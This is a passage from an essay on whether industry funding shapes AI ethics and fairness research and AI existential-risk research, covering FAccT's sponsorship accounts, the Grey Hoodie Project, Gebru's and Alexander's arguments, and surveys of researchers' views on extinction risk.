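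Defenders of the field can point to findings that hurt its sponsors. In 2021 FAccT published the paper on large language models that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, although Google was a sponsor that year. Young and colleagues cite the same episode as proof of interference. Both readings are fair, since FAccT accepted the paper despite Google's sponsorship, but Google had tried to stop its employees from publishing it. The episode counts against the idea that sponsors control what FAccT publishes, but it doesn't show how much people who work for these companies, or hope to, hold back.

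The field's critics have also campaigned against company money, with some success. In 2018 researchers in Cardiff and Amsterdam withdrew from a privacy conference because its sponsors included Palantir, a surveillance company that worked for US immigration enforcement. Their protest grew into Funding Matters, a campaign asking computing conferences to adopt rules on sponsorship. American scholars made a similar demand of a privacy law conference the next year. In 2021 a group within FAccT complained that authors did not have to disclose their funding and that company employees were co-writing audits of their employers' products. FAccT introduced more detailed disclosures in 2022. All this would be unlikely if companies had captured the field outright. But Palantir was an easier sponsor to give up than Google or Microsoft, which employ many people in the field, and none of these campaigns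 gave academics their own computing resources.

Researchers at companies also answer that they can change products from inside. Young and colleagues acknowledge that the industry's presence at FAccT is meant to connect research to design decisions that affect billions of people. But Gebru told the Washington Post, according to Biometric Update, that even while she worked at Google she found it easier to influence the company through outside pressure. Whittaker said, in a quotation on the AI Now Institute's website (*Critics raise alarm over Big Tech's most powerful tools*), "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue." Both are former employees who left on bad terms or became prominent critics, and people who quietly fixed a product have less reason to talk to newspapers. A good example of a costly change made from inside would answer the charge of ethics washing in that case,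 but it would not answer Whittaker's point about dependence, because a company's staff depend on it more than anyone else does.

### What the existential-risk side says

Someone worried about extinction could make a different case against fairness research. A company can often address a complaint about bias by retraining a model or adding a filter, and carry on building larger models at the same speed. It would lose far more by slowing down to avoid a catastrophe. A company could therefore support fairness research without giving up much, and would have more reason to if the researchers also dismissed extinction risk as science fiction, since that would help companies that oppose regulation.

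Hardly anyone seems to have made this case in public. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who mostly sympathises with the safety side, planned an essay on the quarrel expecting to find both camps making similar accusations. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he instead found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. That is one partisan's reading of the literature, but it agrees with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that ethics papers were more prone to discredit the other field. Häggström speculated that ethics researchers dismiss extinction risk because of a habit of mocking science fiction, a political outlook that looks for privileged and marginalised groups, and the off-putting effect of arguments about people in the far future, but he did not suggest company money as a reason.

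Eliezer Yudkowsky has been harsher. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he guessed that a faction in the field of AI bias was stretching the meaning of words like "safety" "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He was accusing a rival faction of sabotage, and his accusation did not involve companies.

The source that comes closest to making the full charge is *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Abdalla, a computer scientist who had compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, said that a lot of AI ethics research was seen as a way to delay or prevent legislation. The host, Lucas Perry, agreed that it was cheaper for a company to look responsible than to be responsible. But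 the accusation came from Abdalla, who was affiliated with a university ethics centre, and the institute took no position on it. The evidence against the tobacco industry was also much stronger, because lawsuits exposed internal documents in which its research council refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Abdalla's account of the Partnership on AI relied on the article in The Intercept, so it does not independently corroborate that article.

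Writers on the existential-risk side accuse the AI industry, rather than ethics and fairness researchers, of playing down the danger for profit. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, blames industry insiders and political groups for spreading the idea that warnings about AI are a paid campaign. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, remarks in passing that Yann LeCun, the only one of three famous AI pioneers who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, both argued that extinction risk from AI is not real. Häggström found the pairing awkward but did not accuse Mitchell of working for anyone.

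The opposite accusation is much easier to find. Kayser-Bril (2026), for instance, makes it in the headline of an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. One reason for the imbalance may be that many existential-risk researchers want allies. According to GZERO Media's *ok doomer*, the physicist Max Tegmark has said that people who worry about losing control of AI must support those who warn about immediate harms. Another reason may be prudence, since existential-risk researchers have so many friends at AI companies that critics could easily turn the accusation back on them.

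The charge could be true even though few people make it, but it fits the facts poorly. Much of what the ethics community has asked for would be expensive for companies. A ban on facial recognition would end sales of the technology, and Ochigame wanted courts to stop using risk scores altogether. Dismissing extinction risk doesn't imply loyalty to the companies either. Whittaker, who has called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", is among the industry's fiercest critics. To prove the charge, an accuser would have to show that companies favoured researchers who dismissed extinction risk, or that researchers became more dismissive after taking company money.

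## The charge against existential-risk and effective-altruist research

Timnit Gebru made the best-known early version of the charge against existential-risk research in her Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). It came out on 30 November, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt and on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Gebru's article

According to Gebru, effective altruists believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at almost any mental task, is probably inevitable and could exterminate us. They therefore want to make sure that it turns out well, and their richest donors have funded companies, institutes and student groups with that aim. OpenAI began with such a mission. When it released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, other companies raced to build larger models, and Gebru argues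 that the race harmed marginalised people in the name of safety. For example, OpenAI lifted its restriction on sharing realistic faces made by its image generator after newer companies such as Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic".

Her best evidence is that Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried all funded work on AI risk and also invested in Anthropic. This is a real conflict of interest, because someone who owns part of an AI company gains from research that makes such companies look trustworthy. But, as a commenter objected when a user reposted the article on an effective altruist forum, it doesn't show that the money changed the research. Some of her other evidence is weaker. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk spoke at effective altruist conferences in 2013 and 2015, but that hardly proves that the movement's ideas led them to back OpenAI. She doesn't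 connect Stability AI or Meta, whose science model Galactica she also criticises, to the movement's donors, and both companies may have joined the race simply to make money.

Gebru's account also reverses the order of events in most stories of capture. The drug companies already had products to sell when they sought helpful cardiologists, whereas she describes believers who helped to create the AI companies. A ban on company money would do little about that.

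### The TESCREAL paper

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the origins of this belief system and named it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or the settlement of space. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym was convenient because figures such as Nick Bostrom had links to so many of these movements that listing them each time had become unmanageable.

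The paper's main thesis, which Gebru's institute sets out on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the drive to build AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movement, and that companies use talk of "safety" to escape accountability for the harm they do. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that people can test a system built for a particular job, such as transcribing Māori speech, against that job's requirements, but can't properly test whether AGI is safe because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. They recommend building systems with defined tasks instead, a proposal that Jaiswal (2025) summarises for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

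In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan asks whether the label explains anything. One reason for doubt is that it covers people with opposite aims, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build superhuman AI, and others who are building it as fast as they can. An idea's ancestry also doesn't determine whether it is true or whether it serves a company today. The paper's engineering argument doesn't depend on ancestry and is more useful for judging safety research. But it is an argument against building AGI, so many existential-risk researchers could accept it.

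### Three accusations

Most people who repeat the charge mean something simpler than eugenics. Alexander, a blogger with long-standing ties to rationalism and effective altruism, distinguishes three accusations and argues against all of them.

The first accusation is that talk of extinction advertises the product, because software powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to be useful at work. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which put extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Investment in AI then soared. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. The accusation needs evidence that customers or investors paid more because of the warnings.

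The second is that extinction talk distracts from present harms. In 2023 an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a committee of Britain's House of Lords later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. AlgorithmWatch takes a milder line in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, where Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but find the debate about superintelligence too weak analytically to guide policy. *Big bang, low bar* replies to Nature that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't settle how much of a limited budget the research should get.

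The third accusation is that alarm about AI leads to rules that shut out rivals. If lawmakers come to think that only a few trusted companies can handle AI, licensing keeps everyone else out, much as Stigler said it did in the licensed trades. The accusation spread as reporters wrote about congressional fellows funded by effective altruist donors. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) gives a libertarian version, arguing that fear of superintelligence makes AI development more secretive and concentrates it in fewer hands. That could happen without anyone intending it, so this version is easier to defend than the claim that companies planned it.

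These accusations need different evidence, and someone can believe one without the others. A company advertising its product needs people to find it impressive, but to get protection from rivals it needs lawmakers to think the product is dangerous enough to restrict.

### The same charge from opponents of regulation

Marc Andreessen and David Sacks also make the third accusation, but they want few rules of any kind, whereas Gebru's allies fear that the companies will write weak rules in place of strong ones. In Andreessen's 2023 essay, the "bootleggers" are company heads who hope that regulation will protect them from start-ups and open-source software. His firm invests in start-ups, so the rules he describes would hurt it.

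In November 2025, a month after his attack on Anthropic, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Eva Roytburg (2025) reported the claim in Fortune, in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

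The map is evidence that funding is concentrated, which Coefficient Giving itself admits. The poll is very weak evidence of what that funding did, because China and the United States differ in far more than their exposure to effective altruists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection when he told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead of the things the billionaires talk about. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, those fears would probably look more like the donors' own. Sacks has a stake too, since he comes from the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and has long favoured leaving the industry unregulated.

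### Alexander's first argument: outsiders are just as worried

Alexander replied in October 2026 that all three stories are "clearly false". He first points to experts who don't work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began to warn about AI catastrophe in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Bengio, a professor in Montreal. Hinton was hardly an outsider, since he had worked at Google for a decade and left only that spring, as Alexander mentions a few lines earlier. His departure still helps Alexander's case, because he no longer had a salary to protect when he spoke out.

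Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo are also former insiders, who both left OpenAI. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. (Alexander and Kokotajlo have since written an AI forecast together.) People who risk money to say something probably believe it. But former employees may have got their beliefs from the companies they left, so their views don't show what someone who had never worked there would think.

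Alexander bases that on a survey of 1,580 researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI and has received grants from Coefficient Giving. He reports that over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted to give safety research a higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers this survey, the 2024 round, which used almost the same method as the previous year's.

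AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that for the 2023 round the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% (2,778 people) took part. Almost everyone who started the survey answered a broad question about extremely bad outcomes and a question about extinction or something similar, which had three wordings assigned at random. Counting each wording separately, the median answer was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

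People who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines. Their median was also 5%, so activists did not produce the result. But it is odd to treat a number as expert judgement when people who have barely considered the question give the same one. AI Impacts admits that answers shift with the wording and that many respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind. In a different study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

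Some critics think the survey itself prompted the fears it recorded. Scientific American ran an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threat was not their main worry (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). In the UCL survey, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks and only 9% said the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who ran the UCL survey, suggest in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that a few powerful voices push the public debate towards extremes.

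The two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest. A researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm, name disinformation as the main worry and still see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, though that survey is a rival to its own. Both teams collected their answers in 2024 or earlier, and opinion seems to have moved since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

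This evidence refutes the idea that only companies and their friends worry about catastrophe. It does not fully support Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned", which would require directly comparing company and university researchers with similar jobs. AI Impacts reports that both groups had medians of at least 5% in 2023, which shows no sign of a large gap.

### Alexander's second argument: the worry came before the companies

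Dario Amodei debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, by then at OpenAI, he worried about what would happen once many organisations were building AGI, and hoped they would cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that the leading laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win.

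Sam Altman fits the pattern too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. The paper also quotes a similar warning from Elon Musk, but Musk gave it in 2017, after he had helped found OpenAI.

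These dates are strong evidence that Amodei and Altman did not invent the danger to sell a product. If anything, they support Gebru's claim that people with these beliefs went on to build the companies. But they don't explain what the companies do with the belief now. Amodei may have been sincere in 2013 and may still be today, but he now owns a large stake in a company with a reputation for caution, and his beliefs have become hard to separate from his financial interests.

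### Alexander's third argument: the plots would be stupid

Alexander's remaining argument, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" if real, has considerable merit. Few industries try to attract customers by saying that their product may kill them. Extinction is also an ineffective campaign theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and children did best.

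The companies would also be choosing an odd way to get friendly regulation. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026), the Trump administration has mostly resisted binding rules and considers a slowdown dangerous because it expects China to carry on. A company that wanted favours from this government would therefore do better to talk about beating China.

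But a plan that is stupid for the industry could be sensible for one company. A firm known for taking the danger seriously may find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers and reassure cautious customers, and a rule it already follows costs it less than it costs a rival. A company also loses little by asking for the ability to slow down one day, so whether it supports a specific law that would cost it money now is better evidence of its motives.

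### Testing the distraction claim

The second accusation is the easiest of the three to test by experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, running three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. They randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

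The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the third, they answered all three questions. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read the existential headlines should have rated immediate risks lower than the control group did.

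On the whole, the existential headlines didn't distract people from immediate harms. They raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also slightly raised belief that AI could cause immediate harms, though the third study confirmed this only weakly. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

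The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The three studies tested 69 hypotheses, so a few such results will turn up by chance, and after a correction for this the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not reappear in the larger third study. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that alarming headlines make ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs.

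But critics who speak of distraction often mean funders and governments. Survey respondents can give every risk a high score, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two risks, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Five headlines read in one sitting are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Budgets and legislative agendas from before and after the alarm of 2023 would be better evidence on that question than another survey.

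### Safety advocates against the companies

Events in the autumn of 2026 count against the charge that existential-risk researchers work for the AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post from Coxon's thread, which had over 24 million views within two days. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote, adding that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they speak to the press. If that is true, it weakens the theory that the companies use fear as advertising, since they would then exaggerate it in public. This is one person's account, but Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, according to Alexander, and could easily have stayed quiet. Others then came forward. Chivers's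 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

In October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, whose title is its advice. The companies need such people, so a mass departure would hurt them. (Bengio runs a non-profit AI laboratory, LawZero, which might hire some of them.)

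On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included Max Tegmark, Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

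The statement could have cost Anthropic money, because the company was about to sell shares to the public. It also came from a group that has received grants from Coefficient Giving, which gets much of its money from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. On a simple theory of capture, those grants should have kept the group quiet. But the group's tie to a competitor deserves the same scrutiny. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's company xAI for a token salary, and xAI gains when customers lose faith in Anthropic. Readers can still check whether Anthropic dropped its commitments.

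These attacks rule out the idea that the whole community serves the companies, but the charge could still be true of part of it, because the community is divided over whether to work for them. Alexander himself opposes quitting and raising the alarm, a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He supports a global pause, but if there isn't one he wants the more careful companies to get ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder and one of the donors Gebru named in 2022, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race, because in both cases "the good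 guys" must build dangerous AI first.

### Sincere beliefs and selective money

Alexander's evidence is mostly about whether the researchers are sincere, and he is largely right that they are. But Morganroth was also sincere about his heart drugs, and drug companies' money still helped make his method the standard.

Something similar could happen among people who fear extinction. Some think nobody should build superhuman AI, and others think careful people should build it first. An AI company has good reason to hire the second kind and little reason to hire someone who wants to close it down. A donor with shares in the company might have the same preference, perhaps without noticing it. The careful builders could end up with most of the jobs, computing power and students. The applications that companies and donors turned down might show whether this has happened, but the 2013 transcript and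 surveys of what researchers believe today can't.

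## How to trace company money in ethics and fairness research

Anyone measuring how much company money reaches ethics and fairness research must first decide which firms matter, whether a summer internship counts as much as a grant, how far back to look, and what to do about people who publish no record of their funding. These choices can more than double the estimate.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

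The best-known count of professors' ties to technology companies comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which covered 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched each professor's website and CV for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Huawei and OpenAI. People outside the project had voted on which companies to include, and the list left out Sony, Oracle and Adobe.

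The study used two definitions of a company tie. Under the narrow one, a professor had a tie if they had won at least one grant or award from a listed company. The wide one also counted company money for doctoral or postdoctoral work and any job at one of the companies, including internships and consulting. Neither definition had a time limit or a minimum sum. Professors counted as ethics authors if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

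| Professors | Tie | No tie | Unknown | Share of known cases with a tie | Share of all with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grant or award only** | | | | | |
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Ethics authors | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| **Any financial tie** | | | | | |
| All computer science | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
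| Ethics authors | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure is based on 33 people. Another 16 ethics authors couldn't be classified because they had published too little about their funding. If none of them had a tie, the share would be 65%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. For grants and awards alone, the share would be between 39% and 71%, depending on how many of the same 16 people had received them.

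Ethics authors had more ties than computer scientists in general. But AI professors are a fairer comparison, because companies want AI researchers whatever they write about. Among AI professors, 58% had received a grant or award, the same share as among ethics authors. Under the wide definition the gap is 97% to 88%, or about three professors in a group of 33. These figures are weak evidence that companies singled out people who write about ethics.

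They also cover only part of the community. A machine-learning professor with a single fairness paper counted as an ethics author, while lawyers, sociologists and the staff of independent institutes did not appear. Abdalla and Abdalla write that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but they measured whether a professor had ever received any, perhaps as a prize many years earlier.

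Others have since exaggerated the numbers further. In Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, Klaudia Jaźwińska wrote that 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding. That figure covered only professors at four elite universities who had published enough to be classified, and it included people whose only industry tie was a past job.

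Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had interned at Google and received money from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its funds from industry. By his own broad definition, he has a tie to industry, but he still wrote the paper.

### The comparison with tobacco

The comparison between tobacco and technology companies is strongest on timing. In 1954, as cigarette sales fell and the popular press reported evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to work with public health experts and set up a body to fund independent research. Technology companies began paying for ethics programmes in the late 2010s, when their own reputations were worsening.

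There is also some evidence of interference. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing on certain topics. These instructions applied to Google's employees rather than the academics it funds, though Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that grants may go through similar checks. They also point out that Google used their argument itself in 2017, when it dismissed a critical report on its academic funding because the group that wrote it took money from Oracle, a rival.

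The comparison with the tobacco industry fails on intent. Lawsuits exposed tobacco companies' internal documents, but nobody has obtained similar documents from technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that these companies mean to influence academia. The funding also differs, because the tobacco council spent most of its grants on subjects unrelated to smoking and health, whereas Amazon, for example, has paid for research on fairness in AI. A critic of Amazon therefore has to show that it paid for the wrong kind of fairness research, which is much harder than showing that a tobacco company avoided the subject of smoking.

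Researchers often can't study a company's AI system properly without the company's help, whereas anyone could buy a cigarette and test it. AI also does many people some good, so there is less reason to presume bad faith in a grant from an AI company than in one from a tobacco company.

Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for its effect on readers. Academics who saw early drafts had become defensive and insisted that peer review would protect them, but tobacco money did harm in medicine despite peer review.

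### Newer counts

The Grey Hoodie data stop in 2020. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) is a larger and more recent count that covers natural language processing, the branch of computing that produced today's chatbots. It classified 58,687 papers by the employers their authors listed, and about 28% had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, reached 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. At EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, the share was 35% over the whole period, compared with 18% at workshops.

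This method misses many industry ties. It counts a professor with a university address and a large Google grant as having none. It also catches papers that raise little concern, including 1,574 written entirely by company staff, because readers can see who employs them. Bosten and Kleinberg call every paper with a company author a conflict of interest, but "industry tie" would be a safer term. Most of these papers aren't about ethics, and a company has no obvious stake in a topic such as Finnish grammar.

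In a study of 22 million articles from across the sciences, 3.7% of authors with a single employer worked for a company. The figure for language processing looks nearly eight times as high, but it is the share of papers with a company author, not the share of authors who work for companies. If 3.7% of authors worked for companies and were spread at random, about 17% of papers with five authors would include a company author. For the same reason, the share of papers with a company author rises as teams get bigger, even if companies employ the same share of the field.

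Counting only highly cited papers gives an even higher figure. Jaźwińska cites an analysis by Abeba Birhane and others, who found corporate ties, through authors or funding, in nearly 80% of the highly cited machine-learning papers they studied from 2018 and 2019. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied under her article that company laboratories employ many outstanding researchers and publish a great deal, so it is expected that they would write many of the most cited papers. He also suggested that academics may be influencing companies instead, with former professors setting the companies' research agenda.

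### FAccT's accounts for 2022

FAccT is a good worked example because *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) lists what each sponsor gave. (Barocas works at Microsoft Research, and the review describes him as having a conflict of interest.) Sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022: $75,000 each from DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and Luminate; $20,000 from the Sloan Foundation; $10,000 each from the MacArthur Foundation, Naver, LG and Twitter; and $5,000 from Microsoft.

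| Money counted | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies on Abdalla and Abdalla's list, with DeepMind as part of Google | $155,000 | 42% |
| All companies | $260,000 | 71% |
| All companies and Luminate | $335,000 | 92% |

Barocas and Hildebrandt use the 71%. Luminate's money comes from Pierre Omidyar's eBay fortune, so someone interested in technology wealth would say 92%. All three figures are correct, but each suits a different question. Amazon's $75,000 matters more than Luminate's contribution when judging a study of Amazon's hiring software. The 92% is more useful for judging whether the conference could survive a general falling-out with Silicon Valley.

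Barocas and Hildebrandt note that foundations invest their endowments in the stock market, often in companies a conference might want to avoid. A stricter rule could count foundation money as technology money too, but then all the sponsorship might qualify, and the figure would no longer help distinguish between sponsors.

Companies' share of sponsorship is also different from their share of the budget. Sponsors of every kind covered 46% of the conference's $786,500 in expenses. Dietterich wrote that every conference he had helped with paid its core costs from registration fees and used industry money for extras such as student travel, so it could continue without sponsors. FAccT was in a weaker position. Registration brought in $187,000, while Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs at $386,500. The items they name (the venue, streaming, the online platform, event management and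 a fee to ACM) add up to only $336,500. On either figure, FAccT would have been at least $149,500 short without other income. A one-off gift of $223,000 from ACM could have covered the shortfall that year, but it was about to run out.

FAccT still gets an unusual amount from foundations for a computer science conference. Jaźwińska looked at the sponsors of the 25 top computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. The ten that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but no charity or government science agency. EMNLP's *Sponsors* page for 2026 lists only companies. By contrast, EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, names Harvard, the Sloan and MacArthur foundations and several scholarly bodies among its past sponsors.

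### Votes, committees and the 2023 review

FAccT's steering committee votes on sponsors, and in 2022 it turned down Google and Meta. It accepted DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt acknowledge that the committee may have rejected the companies with the most recent scandals while accepting others much like them. Under the rules, the committee normally accepted a sponsor unless a majority voted against it, so the two rejections show that the industry did not control the committee.

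It was well represented there, though. Barocas and Hildebrandt found company ties among 18 of the 72 members, including people who also held university posts. Seven of the 18 were at Microsoft. On the smaller executive committee, two of the six members had such ties.

According to FAccT, one of the eight members of its executive committee in 2026 works for a company, again Microsoft. Another member, now at the Technical University of Munich, was at Sony AI when the review listed him in 2023. The committee therefore has one tie to companies, or two if past jobs count.

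The review lists six risks of sponsorship by companies or foundations. Sponsors may distort the research agenda, compromise the integrity of the research, gain undeserved legitimacy, put off people who object to them, steer attendees' careers, or become able to coerce a conference that depends on them. FAccT's existing rules dealt mainly with the first two, by denying sponsors any say over papers or how the conference spends their money. They did less about careers, since a $75,000 sponsorship still buys eight free places and access to the contact details of attendees who agree to share them, which a company can use for recruiting.

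Barocas and Hildebrandt made 22 recommendations. The policy on FAccT's website in August 2026 matches some of them:

- It states that accepting money does not imply endorsement of the sponsor's values or actions, as they proposed.
- It sends a proposed sponsor to a vote only if at least two committee members object, also as they proposed. Previously every new sponsor faced a vote, so this made it easier for one to get in.
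- It promises budget figures at the conference's town hall meeting and later on its Slack workspace. They had asked for a public budget with each sponsor's contribution.
- It has no 20% limit on what any one sponsor may provide and no quotas for money from industry, government and foundations, though they recommended both.

Meta was a sponsor again by 2025. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) lists it alongside Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. The other two sponsors were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Trustworthy Data Science & Security, a research centre. Seven of the nine sponsors were therefore companies, and an eighth was funded by a technology fortune. These counts don't show how much of the money each sponsor gave. Final budgets are now posted on Slack, so people outside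 that workspace can't repeat the 2022 calculation for 2025 or 2026.

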